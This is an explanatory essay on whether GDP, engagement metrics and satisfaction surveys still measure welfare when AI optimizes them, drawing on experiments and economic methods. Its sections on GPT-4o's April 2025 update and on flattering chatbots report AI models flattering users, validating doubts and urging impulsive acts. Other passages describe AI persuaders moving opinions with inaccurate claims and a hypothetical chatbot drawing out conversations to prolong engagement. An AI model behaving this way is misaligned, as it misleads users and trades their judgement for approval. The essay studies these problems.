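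The exact amounts are uncertain. Only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and students may depend on these platforms more than older people do. The two ways of asking also gave somewhat different results. 60 per cent of TikTok users put a negative money value on its existence, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without it. Participants in the Instagram survey thought the mass deactivation had about a 45 per cent chance of happening, and Bursztyn and colleagues found that those who thought it more likely valued the platform even more negatively.

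The experiment also affects how to read surveys of consumer surplus. Americans said they would need to be paid $98 a month to give up generative AI while others kept using it. If some students or employees use AI mainly because their rivals do, that figure could overstate what they gain from its existence. None of the surplus estimates described so far includes a test for this.

The size of this trap is specific to two platforms in 2023, but the incentive behind it is more general. Bursztyn and colleagues note that a company can raise demand by making life worse for people who don't use its product. They suggest that the green bubbles around Android users' messages on iPhones may work this way, because they show who lacks an iPhone. A system told to maximize sign-ups could search for many more such features, and under revealed preference, each new user would count as evidence of benefit.

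### What people click on and what they say they want

Platforms could ask users what they want instead of inferring it from clicks. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches in February 2023 among 806 American Twitter (now X) users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

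Twitter's own earlier experiments found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. But users only slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets to those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Its political tweets also expressed far more anger (0.75 standard deviations), and its tweets left readers with a worse opinion of the other political side.

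Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted. The new feed was happier and less angry than the algorithm's. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it showed people fewer tweets from their political opponents. It was less hostile because it showed them fewer attacks on their own side, while attacks on their opponents remained about as common as before. On this evidence, asking people what they want corrects some of the faults of ranking by engagement but doesn't produce a feed that everyone would call good for them.

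The differences between feeds were modest, and the experiment tested one algorithm, which ranked posts that people had already written. It measured reactions at a single moment, so it could not show how writers adapt to what the algorithm ranks highly.

### Generated options

Software that writes text or makes video can create options that nobody would otherwise have produced. Kleinberg and colleagues compare today's platforms to a party host who can engineer potato chips to make guests eat as many as possible. In their model, the platform can only choose among the content available, and such software widens that choice. Some of the new content would make users better off. But Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement is a safe guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, and both conditions become less likely as the range of content grows. This result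 is directly relevant to extreme optimization, although it doesn't show how moreish content can become for real people.

Engagement can also mislead without exploiting anyone's impulses. In the same model, it can favour content that takes longer to give people what they came for, such as a series of instructional videos where one short video would do. A chatbot trained to prolong conversations might spread one answer over several replies, and its users might never feel tempted or out of control.

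Evidence is mixed on whether tailoring AI messages to individuals makes them more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than general ones, and another in which tailoring had only small effects. These studies tested single messages or conversations. A system that learned from years of someone's reactions could be more persuasive, but these studies don't show that it would be.

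### Persuasion

AI can also change what people want before they choose. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated it again. The table shows how many more points each kind of persuader moved their ratings than a chat about an unrelated subject did.

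| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (average of two experiments) | 13.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. The AI's advantage seems to come from writing more and faster. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

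The AI's conversations normally contained about 37 checkable claims, compared with about 12 at human speed. Persuasion rose with the number of claims, whether a person or an AI made them, though each added claim seemed to matter less. Faster systems might therefore persuade more, but the experiments did not go far enough to show where the effect would level off.

Persuasion can improve a choice if the claims are true and relevant. But accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal persuasion, and when more of the claims were inaccurate, participants were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. Data on choices therefore do not show whether someone changed her mind because she learned something or because an AI misled her.

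Much of the effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points among those who replied. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, more than three times the increase from professional canvassers. When participants made a new decision about giving about four and a half months later, the researchers could not detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers, or a difference between them.

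These results are evidence that not every choice expresses a stable preference. A purchase made an hour after a persuasive conversation would count fully toward GDP, even if the buyer no longer wanted the product a year later. But the experiments did not test purchases, and giving to charity is not meant to benefit the giver. The participants were also paid volunteers in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and many people would not read that much from a human or AI salesman outside an experiment.

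### The case for trusting choices

People's choices should not be dismissed as evidence about today's products, because most of the measured effects are modest. About two-thirds of social media use does not come from addiction, more than half of the Instagram users in the campus experiment did not want to pay for it to disappear, and Twitter's users slightly preferred the engagement feed overall. For map apps, choices were consistent with welfare. These findings give weaker reason to trust choices under much stronger optimization, because a small gap between engagement and welfare at present levels is little evidence of how large the gap would be then.

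People also learn from experience. Facebook users cut back after a month away, and participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial lost some of their enthusiasm for relationship-seeking chatbots within weeks. If customers leave products that disappoint them, competition should reward better ones. But the Facebook users learned from a break that researchers had arranged, and leaving a platform alone does not solve the problem when all of a person's friends still use it. Learning also takes time, and an AI system could keep changing the product before users work out how the last version affected them.

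The most serious argument for relying on people's choices is that an official who overrules them must judge what is good for them, usually while knowing much less about their lives than they do. The official may also have interests of his own, as may a company that claims to know what its users really want. When people choose for themselves, even with poor information, they at least make the decisions whose results they live with.

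Some remedies leave the decision to the people affected but change when or how they make it. Screen-time limits let people decide before they are tempted, and participants in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment used them. Students could decide together whether to keep a platform on their campus, which would address the fear of being left out. A majority vote would still overrule some people, including many of the 40 per cent of TikTok users who would not have paid to have it removed.

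## Could direct measures of well-being replace GDP?

Direct measures of well-being could correct some of GDP's errors, but nobody has tested them in conditions like those AI might create. The simplest approach is to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. User ratings also rely on reported satisfaction, and high ratings have already helped persuade one AI developer to release a chatbot that flattered its users. A newer method, from Trammell and Jones, relies on what people pay for safety. Its results vary widely with the assumed interest rate, and AI could raise interest rates sharply.

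### Satisfaction and income

Survey researchers ask people either to judge their lives as a whole, often on a scale from 0 to 10, or to report how they feel now or felt yesterday. The answers agree moderately well with friends' and relatives' ratings of the same person's happiness, so the answers contain information about people's lives.

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin described what became known as the Easterlin paradox. Richer people in a country usually report more happiness than poorer ones, but Americans as a whole had not become clearly happier as their country grew richer after the Second World War. *Measuring Social Well Being in The Big Data Era* (2015) cites similar findings from many countries, where GDP rose while reported well-being stayed flat or fell. *Income and Well-Being* gives two common explanations, which are that the pleasure of a raise fades as people get used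 to it, and that people compare their incomes with those of others, so nobody gets ahead when all incomes rise together.

The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the paradox in 2008 with data from more countries and longer periods. They found that each doubling of income goes with roughly the same rise in satisfaction, whether the comparison is between people within a country, between rich and poor countries, or within one country over time. The United States remained an exception. Easterlin replied that changes in income and satisfaction are no longer linked over periods of ten years or more, once booms and recessions have evened out. Part of the dispute may depend on what surveys ask, since *Income Trajectories and Subjective Well-Being* reports some evidence that long-term changes in national income are more closely related to how people judge their lives than to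 how they feel.

### A plateau in the questions

In 2010, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton studied how income relates to Americans' well-being. *The Money Buffer Effect in China* reports that they found income closely related to how people judged their lives, but that daily emotions stopped improving above about $75,000 a year. For about a decade, many people believed that money stops making Americans happier at about that income. In 2021, the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth found no such plateau. He had asked employed Americans at random moments how they felt, and happiness kept rising with each doubling of income.

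Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) then reanalysed Killingsworth's data in *Income and emotional well-being*. They found that happiness levelled off at higher incomes only among the least happy 20 per cent of people. The 2010 study had asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, and most people already gave the happiest answers. Killingsworth and colleagues concluded that these questions could not distinguish between degrees of happiness, so the study had measured how common unhappiness was. This limit of the scale had made it look as though more money stopped improving happiness.

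### Beyond the top of the scale

Happiness rises with income for most Americans earning up to $500,000, according to the Washington Post article *Can money buy happiness?* (Suliman, 2023). If the economy grew 30 per cent a year, average American income would pass that level in about seven years. The people in the data also had jobs and lived among others who earned far less, and both might change in an automated economy.

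Average satisfaction also cannot keep rising with income forever, because the scale has a maximum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average is 7 out of 10 and rises by 0.4 each time income doubles. If incomes grew by 30 per cent a year, the average would reach 10 in about 20 years, and the same trend would put it at 10.8 after 25 years. Once the average reached 10, the scale could not measure any further improvement.

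People would probably change what they meant by a 10 long before that. Someone who rates her life at 7 may be comparing it with the best life she can imagine, and new technology would let her imagine better ones. If average satisfaction stayed at 7 for 20 years, people might feel no better because they had got used to their new wealth, or they might feel much better but judge their lives more strictly. The ratings alone cannot distinguish these cases. Slow growth gives researchers decades to study how standards change, but an AI boom might change them between one survey and the next.

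### Satisfaction as a target

Satisfaction becomes a less reliable measure of well-being when developers train software to raise it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered people or agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an additional training signal. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

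The update passed OpenAI's usual checks. It did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released it. None of the tests before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

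OpenAI fixed the problem within days, as Carl Shulman would expect. But the change was sudden, and users could compare the new version of ChatGPT with the one they had used the week before. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment and had made several changes at once, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

### Experiments with flattering models

Controlled experiments provide better evidence that flattery can raise ratings while making people's judgement worse. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts in which someone described a conflict and an online community judged that person to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the person was not at fault in 51 per cent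 of these cases.

The 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues describes two experiments, with about 800 people in each. In the first, participants read about a conflict, imagined being the person the online community had judged to be in the wrong, and read either a flattering or a non-flattering answer from an AI. In the second, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering version of a chatbot. The table shows how those who got flattering answers differed from the others.

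| Measure | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the AI's answers | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the flattering version more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who chose between the versions by participants' ratings would therefore release the one that made people less willing to apologise. The experiments measured whether people intended to apologise, not whether they later did. In the second experiment, nobody outside the conflict had established who was right, so some participants may have had little to apologise for.

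Many people still prefer flattery when they can compare it with something else. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. When they chose which to continue with, 54.6 per cent picked the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

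A later experiment, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), compared an ordinary AI with an objective version and two flattering ones. Participants trusted the objective version about half a point less than the ordinary one on a five-point scale, and rated it lower for respect. Their ratings of the ordinary version did not differ significantly from those of the flattering versions. These results suggest that a developer would lose approval by making a model more objective but might gain little by making it more flattering, because ordinary models may already have most of the appeal that flattery can provide.

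People's ratings can still reflect some kinds of harm. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with AI that could give users false beliefs, distort their judgements about what matters, or lead them to act in ways they would not otherwise choose. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, including when there were signs that they had actually come to believe something false. But they gave a thumbs-up much less often than average when there were signs that the AI had distorted their values or actions. One plausible reason is that people can regret a message they sent on a chatbot's advice, but don't know when a belief they hold is false. The ratings applied to whole conversations, and the study could not compare them with how the same people would have rated other answers.

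Some people may also benefit from flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some ChatGPT users valued its approval as emotional support in difficult times. Others found its praise meaningless once they noticed that it would agree with anything, and some lost confidence in work it had praised. On an experiential account of welfare, comfort from undeserved praise still counts as a gain, at least until the user learns that the praise was undeserved.

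These experiments tested chatbot ratings, which are more vulnerable to optimization pressure than national surveys of life satisfaction. A developer can collect millions of ratings a day and train on them, while a national survey may reach a few thousand people a year. But if a government made life satisfaction its main goal, AI systems that talked to most citizens every day could influence their answers. The systems could raise scores by helping people live better, but also by persuading them to expect less or putting them in a good mood shortly before the survey.

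### Inferring welfare from the value of life

Trammell and Jones start from the value of a statistical life (VSL), the money people require, per unit of risk, to accept a small added risk of death. *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* gives the example of workers who want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more worker in every 10,000. Dividing $1,000 by 1/10,000 gives a VSL of $10 million.

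A high VSL can mean that people value their lives highly or that they care little about an extra dollar. Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, showed that the value of life may rise faster than consumption under standard assumptions about preferences. The method therefore has to separate the two. Let W be the utility a person expects from the rest of her life, with death counted as zero, and let m be the utility of one more dollar of spending. The growth rate of W follows in four steps:

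1. A small added risk of death d costs her W × d in expected utility, and a payment of x dollars gives her m × x. The payment exactly makes up for the risk when m × x = W × d. Since the VSL is x/d, it equals W/m.
2. It follows that W = VSL × m. Nobody can observe m directly, but the growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, so W grows at the rate of the VSL plus the rate of m.
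3. Saving reveals how fast m changes. If she saves a dollar, it earns interest at a rate i, but she discounts utility that comes a year later at a rate ρ. She is content with the amount she saves only if m falls at the rate i − ρ, which exactly offsets the benefit of waiting.
4. The growth rate of m is therefore ρ − i, which gives

growth of W = growth of the VSL + ρ − i.

The formula uses ordinary dollars, so it needs neither a price index nor homothetic preferences. In principle it also covers new goods, clean air and political freedom, because these make life more worth keeping. Nathan Rothschild, the richest person in the world in the 1830s, died at 58 of an infection that about $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today. Income comparisons miss much of the gain from such medicines, but the value people place on staying alive should reflect it.

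### The United States since 1940

Trammell and Jones apply the formula to the United States in the version of their paper they presented in March 2026. For 1940 to 1980 they use Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn's estimates of the VSL, which are based on the extra pay for dangerous jobs. For 2024 they use the Department of Transportation's figure of $13.7 million. The discount rate is 1 per cent. The interest rate is the rate on Treasury bills, which are short-term government debt, plus one percentage point, because people accept a lower return on these bills in exchange for their convenience. All figures in the table are per cent a year, and some do not add up exactly because of rounding.

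| Period | Growth of VSL | Discount rate | Interest rate | Growth of lifetime utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 10.6 | 1 | 1.5 | 10.1 |
| 1950–1960 | 3.2 | 1 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 1960–1970 | 11.5 | 1 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| 1970–1980 | 9.6 | 1 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4 | 1 | 4.9 | −0.5 |
| 1940–2024 | 6.0 | 1 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

Growth of 2.3 per cent a year for 84 years multiplies lifetime utility by 6.9. A second calculation, which assumes that the value of a statistical life rises in proportion to income, gives 5.1. Both results are consistent with the final paper, which Trammell and Jones published in June 2026. It reports a more than fivefold gain, compared with about a doubling by standard methods.

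The figures for single decades are hard to believe. They imply that Americans' lifetime utility rose by about 12 per cent in the 1950s and then doubled in the 1960s. This looks more like error in the VSL estimates than a change in people's lives. The fall of about 20 per cent since 1980 is also doubtful, because the method of estimating the VSL changes during that period. In an earlier essay, *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell worried that little could be learned by extending Costa and Kahn's figures with the government's, because different methods produce such different values.

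Raising the interest rate by one percentage point lowers the growth of lifetime utility by one percentage point a year, which more than halves the total gain over 84 years. The next table uses the March version's second calculation.

| Interest rate | Lifetime utility in 2024 (1940 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Treasury bills | 11.9 |
| Treasury bills + 1 point | 5.1 |
| Treasury bills + 2 points | 2.2 |
| Treasury bills + 3 points | about 1 |
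| Treasury bills + 4 points | 0.4 |

The final paper reports a similar fall for the last case. Other assumptions matter almost as much. In the March version, lifetime utility rises about 21-fold if the VSL rises by 1.3 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in income, but barely rises if the VSL rises by only 0.7 per cent. The calculations also assume that savers can buy annuities, which pay them more in return for giving up their savings when they die. Without annuities, utility grows about one point a year faster.

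A fivefold gain in lifetime utility since 1940 would also imply that people today should prefer a 75 per cent chance of immediate death to swapping lives with someone from 1940, because death counts as zero. Few people would probably make that choice, which suggests that something other than better lives raised the VSL.

### Informed trade-offs

Trammell considers several other explanations. People may have become more afraid of death for reasons unrelated to how good their lives are, such as losing their belief in heaven. They may also have changed their minds about how dangerous some jobs are. If miners once thought mining safer than it was and later learned the truth, they would demand more pay for the same risk, and the VSL would rise even if their lives were no better. Trammell takes his results as a little evidence for each explanation, including a real rise in utility.

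The method relies on people knowing the risks they accept. Payson, Dwyer and Payson, in *The True Value of, the Value of a Statistical Life (VSL)*, argue that this assumption conflicts with how governments regulate safety. Regulators hire epidemiologists and engineers to find workplace dangers because ordinary workers don't know about them. Poor workers may also accept dangerous jobs at low pay because they have little choice.

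A constant error would do less harm than this suggests, because the formula uses only the growth of the VSL. If workers always demanded half of what they would want with full information, the growth rate would still be correct. But AI could change how well people understand risks. An AI assistant might teach workers about dangers they had overlooked, frighten them, or falsely reassure them. Any of these would change the VSL, and the formula would count that as a change in welfare.

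Economists could check the method against reported happiness, but Viscusi (2020), in *Wellbeing measures of mortality risks*, points out that the VSL is highest in middle age, when reported happiness is lowest. Some mismatch is expected, because the VSL also depends on how much people have to spend and how many years they have left, while happiness surveys are about the present. Even so, the comparison gives little reason to trust either measure where there is no other evidence.

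### If AI raised interest rates

Explosive growth would probably raise interest rates sharply. If spending per person rose by 30 per cent a year and the value of an extra dollar fell in proportion, savers with a discount rate of 1 per cent would require interest of about 31 per cent. If the value of a statistical life (VSL) grew by 33 per cent a year, lifetime utility would then grow by 33 + 1 − 31 = 3 per cent a year, or about 35 per cent over a decade. With a correct interest rate of 27 per cent, utility would instead double over the decade, and with a rate of 35 per cent it would fall by about 10 per cent. The estimate is this sensitive because it is a small difference between large numbers, and economists already disagree by several percentage points about the right rate when rates are low.

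A surprise could also make the formula inaccurate, because last year's interest rate reflects only what savers expected at the time. Suppose news of an AI breakthrough made people feel so much richer that an extra dollar was worth half as much to them. They would pay twice as many dollars for the same safety, so the VSL would double even if lifetime utility stayed the same, and the formula would show welfare doubling. Good and bad surprises might roughly cancel out over many ordinary years, but an AI transition might happen only once.

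The formula could also fail if owners of capital got rich while other people lost their jobs. Interest rates would mostly reflect the decisions of people with savings, but estimates of the VSL come mainly from workers. Suppose displaced workers' VSL fell by 10 per cent a year while an extra dollar became 5 per cent more valuable to them each year. Their lifetime utility would fall by about 5 per cent a year, but with an interest rate of 31 per cent, the formula would show it falling by 40 per cent a year.

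Automation might eventually remove the evidence too. Kniesner and Viscusi note in *A Tale of the Tails* that research on the VSL mostly studies how much extra pay workers receive for risk. If robots took over mining, construction and other dangerous work, few workers would still receive that extra pay. Economists could still look at what people pay for safer cars or better medical care, but AI systems might be advising the buyers and designing the options.

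## Can we tell when an indicator has left the range in which it was tested?

Statisticians can often tell from past records alone that an economy has entered new conditions, but it is much harder to tell whether an indicator still tracks welfare there. That requires data from the new conditions and a direct measure of welfare, and the answer may take years. Drug regulators face a similar problem with blood tests and scans, and their approach could be adapted to GDP and engagement.

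### Checking one number

The simplest check is whether a value has occurred before. If researchers have compared GDP with health and satisfaction only in countries growing by up to 10 per cent a year, growth of 30 per cent is outside the tested range. But many economic figures trend upwards, so they would fail this check in most years, usually by a very small margin. How far a value lies beyond past experience is therefore more informative than whether it is a record.

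*The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) explains why distance from the data matters. American data can show roughly how much a president's approval would fall if inflation rose by 2 percentage points. The same statistical model will also produce an estimate for a rise of 200 points, with a confidence interval, but that estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. The confidence interval doesn't account for the risk that this shape is wrong, because it is calculated on the assumption that the model is right.

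They also prove a limit on how far two models can disagree. Suppose both give the same prediction at the centre of the data, X*, and their slopes are never steeper than L₁ and L₂. Their predictions at another point x then differ by at most

(L₁ + L₂) × |x − X*|.

The possible disagreement therefore grows in proportion to the distance from the data. In the earlier example, where welfare is X − X²/200, the straight line fitted between 0 and 10 is wrong by about 0.08 at X = 10, by 10 at X = 50 and by 190 at X = 200.

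### Checking combinations

An economy can combine indicator values in a way never observed before, even if each value is within its past range. Suppose researchers have 100 yearly observations of different countries. In 90, growth is 2 per cent and workers receive 60 per cent of national income. In five, growth is 8 per cent and workers receive 60 per cent, and in the last five, growth is 2 per cent and workers receive 40 per cent. If an automated economy grew by 8 per cent and workers received 40 per cent, a separate range check on each number would find nothing unusual, although none of the observations combines the two.

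King and Zeng's test would catch this case. It checks whether a new case lies inside the convex hull of the data, which for two variables is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points on a chart. A case lies inside the hull if it equals some weighted average of past cases. Here, a weighted average can reach 8 per cent growth only if it uses just the five fast-growing cases, and their labour share is 60 per cent, so the automated economy lies outside the hull. King and Zeng found a way to run this test in seconds even with many variables.

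They pair it with a measure of distance. For each variable, they divide the difference between two cases by the variable's range in the data, then average the results. The automated economy is 0.5 away from the nearest past cases. By their rule of thumb, a past case is near if it is closer than roughly the average distance between pairs of cases, which is about 0.1 here, so no past case is near the automated economy.

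The distance measure also detects gaps inside the hull. An economy with 5 per cent growth and a 50 per cent labour share is also 0.5 away from every past case, but the hull test counts it as familiar because it lies on the hull's edge, halfway between the two unusual groups.

Researchers may be extrapolating without knowing it. King and Zeng took 5,814 yearly observations of countries from data that political scientists had used to study the effects of democracy. They asked what would happen if every autocracy became a full democracy and every full democracy an autocracy. About 72 per cent of the resulting cases lay outside the convex hull of the data. There have been autocracies that resembled Poland in 1990, for instance, but none that resembled Canada in 1996.

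### Too many variables

The hull test becomes less useful as the number of variables grows. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball with d dimensions. When d is large, a new point will almost certainly fall outside the hull of the old ones unless their number exceeds about

2^(d/2)/d.

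This is about 1,100 points for 30 variables and 11 trillion for 100. Real data can require even more points. Balestriero and his co-authors compared new images with collections of 50,000 to a million old ones. When they described each image by 10 numbers, 81 to 95 per cent of the new images fell inside the hull, but with 30 numbers at most 22 per cent did.

National statistics are much scarcer than images. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that when there are more variables than observations, a new point almost never lies in the hull. A country with 80 years of annual data and 100 indicators would therefore fail the test every year. Analysts can avoid this by using only a few indicators, but the result then depends on which ones they choose.

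A measure can also keep working outside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues stress that image-recognition programs work well on pictures outside the hull of their training data. The test is therefore better at showing where to check for problems than at showing that a measure has failed.

Engineers sometimes build the test into the optimization. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) describes methods that accept only solutions inside the hull of the data a program learned from. This limit may be too strict when there are many variables, so the paper also describes an enlarged hull. A company could limit an AI system's search for new products in the same way, but someone would have to decide how far beyond tested designs the search could go.

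### Testing whether the relationship has changed

Structural-break tests ask whether the relationship between two quantities has changed. Van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, reviews several. The oldest, which Gregory Chow proposed in 1960, fits one relationship to the whole period and then separate ones before and after a suspected break. It calculates

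W = T × (S − S₀ − S₁)/(S₀ + S₁),

where T is the number of observations, S is the sum of squared errors from the single relationship, and S₀ and S₁ are the sums from the separate ones. A large W means that two relationships fit much better than one.

A few observations from new conditions can be as informative as thousands from old ones. In the quadratic example, about 3,000 observations between X = 0 and X = 10 gave an even chance of detecting the bend. Once the straight line is well established, three or four observations around X = 20 would give about the same chance, long before welfare peaks at X = 100. But those observations must include a direct measure of welfare, because the test compares welfare with X.

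Tests on real economic data are slower. If nobody knows when the break happened, researchers can test each possible date, but they usually leave out dates in the first and last 15 per cent of the period, where the test is unreliable. With 80 years of annual data, this excludes any break in the last 12 years. If output grew by 30 per cent a year, it would rise 23-fold in that time.

A newer test, by Donald Andrews, checks whether the latest prediction errors are unusually large, which would suggest a recent break. In van Norden's simulations, such tests detected a lasting change of 0.7 percentage points in annual productivity growth within five years only about half the time, and a change of 1.4 points within two years slightly more than half the time. A dramatic AI transition would be easier to detect, but the test can also give a false alarm when volatility rises.

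The American productivity boom of the 1990s shows that a change in trend can take years to recognize. Economists now generally date the boom's start to the middle of the decade, but professional forecasters barely changed their estimates of long-run growth until 1999. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) applied formal tests to productivity in American manufacturing. According to van Norden, the tests pointed to a break around 1994 in some series and in 1997 in others.

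*Monitoring Structural Change* (Chu, White and Stinchcombe, 1996) shows that an ordinary break test, repeated indefinitely as new data arrive, will eventually report a break that never happened. The paper offers procedures that control the overall risk of a false alarm. In simulations, how soon these procedures detected a real change depended on its size.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that statistical relationships between economic quantities come from people's decisions, which depend on what they expect to happen. If a policy changes what people can reasonably expect, they will decide differently, and the old relationship no longer holds.

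One of his examples is consumer spending. Suppose people spend a share k of the income they expect to last, but do not raise their spending when income rises only temporarily. A statistician who compares spending with total income will then find that an extra dollar of income goes with extra spending of

k × P/(P + V),

where P is the variance of lasting income and V is the variance of temporary income. With k = 0.9 and V twice as large as P, the result is 0.3. If the government then announces a permanent tax cut of $100 and people believe it, they will spend $90 more, not the $30 that past data suggest.

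The past data were correct, and the statistician's forecasts may have been excellent until the tax cut. Lucas argued that accurate short-term forecasts are no evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new policy. Forecasters kept their models accurate partly by adjusting them after a run of errors, which helps with next year's forecast but doesn't help predict the effects of an untried policy.

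The same reasoning applies to engagement once a company starts training software to keep users on its product. Lucas noted that relationships can also drift even without a change in policy, because technology changes how firms produce things. His argument gives a reason to expect past relationships to shift, but we can't use it to predict when or by how much.

### What drug regulators do

Drug trials often use a surrogate endpoint, such as a blood test or scan result, instead of measuring how patients feel or how long they live. This saves time, but some treatments have greatly improved the surrogate while making patients worse off. The international guideline *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* therefore warns that the relationship between a surrogate and patients' health seen with one drug may not hold for a drug that works differently, even if both treat the same disease.

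The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides case by case whether to accept a surrogate, depending partly on the disease, the patients and how the drug works. According to the FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*, a company can rely on bone density to show that an osteoporosis drug works in men, but only after showing that the drug prevents spinal fractures in women past menopause. Blood pressure, by contrast, is acceptable for high-blood-pressure drugs that work in many different ways. The FDA updates the table every six months and leaves out surrogates that supported early approval of a drug if later trials failed to find the expected benefit.

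The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* reports that many supposedly validated surrogates lack enough evidence of a link to patients' health. But regulators do have a procedure for asking whether old evidence applies to a new treatment.

*Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* lists three kinds of evidence for a surrogate: a plausible biological link to patients' health, evidence that the surrogate predicts how patients fare, and trials showing that treatments which improve the surrogate also improve patients' health. GDP does well on the first two, since richer people can buy more of what they need and people in richer countries generally live better. There is much less evidence of the third kind, that a given technology or policy which raises GDP also raises welfare. Trammell's point about technology paths implies that comparisons between countries can't provide this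 evidence.

Applied to AI, repeated validation would mean checking GDP again when AI starts to raise output in a new way, and engagement again when companies start to design products in a new way. The checks could include these comparisons:

| Comparison | For GDP | For engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Illness and deaths in places that adopt AI early and in similar places that do not | Sleep, mood and loneliness among people randomly assigned to different versions |
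| Time use | How much free time people gain and how they spend it | What people give up to use the product |
| Stated preference | Whether people would return to life before the change | What people would pay to keep the product, alone or if everyone else lost it too |
| Long-run follow-up | The same households over several years | The same users after a year, including those who left |

These studies are practical for engagement because large platforms have millions of users. Researchers would need roughly 1,600 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, which is about the size of the effect on loneliness in the trial that paid people to give up AI assistants. The harder problem is that an AI product, unlike a drug in a trial, may change every few weeks. By the time a one-year study ends, the company may have withdrawn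 the version that people used. The company could keep some users on the old version, but the result might still not apply to the new one.

Nobody can randomly assign whole economies to automation, so evidence about GDP would be weaker. Places that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that also affect health, and their gains or losses may spread to their neighbours.

### When indicators disagree

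Indicators that usually move together can give an earlier warning when they diverge. If output rises quickly while health or satisfaction falls, at least one of them has probably stopped tracking welfare as it used to. This warning would have appeared in the United States before the Civil War, when average income rose while men's average height fell.

Many alarms would be false. Suppose the gap between two indicators varies from year to year following a normal distribution, and that a real break happens in one year out of 50 and shifts the gap by three standard deviations. The table uses these invented numbers to show what happens at two alarm thresholds.

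| Gap that raises an alarm | Ordinary years with a false alarm | Breaks detected in the first year | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 4.6% | 84% | 73% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.3% | 50% | 21% |

The sensitive alarm detects most breaks, but nearly three-quarters of its warnings are false. Over 20 ordinary years, it would have about a 61 per cent chance of sounding at least once. The stricter alarm gives more reliable warnings but fails to detect half of all breaks within their first year. Real indicators would probably produce more false alarms than this, because recessions, epidemics and changes in survey questions can cause large temporary gaps.

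A disagreement between indicators also doesn't show which one is wrong. For example, economists still dispute whether the Easterlin paradox reflects a problem with income, with the happiness surveys or with neither.

### What these checks can miss

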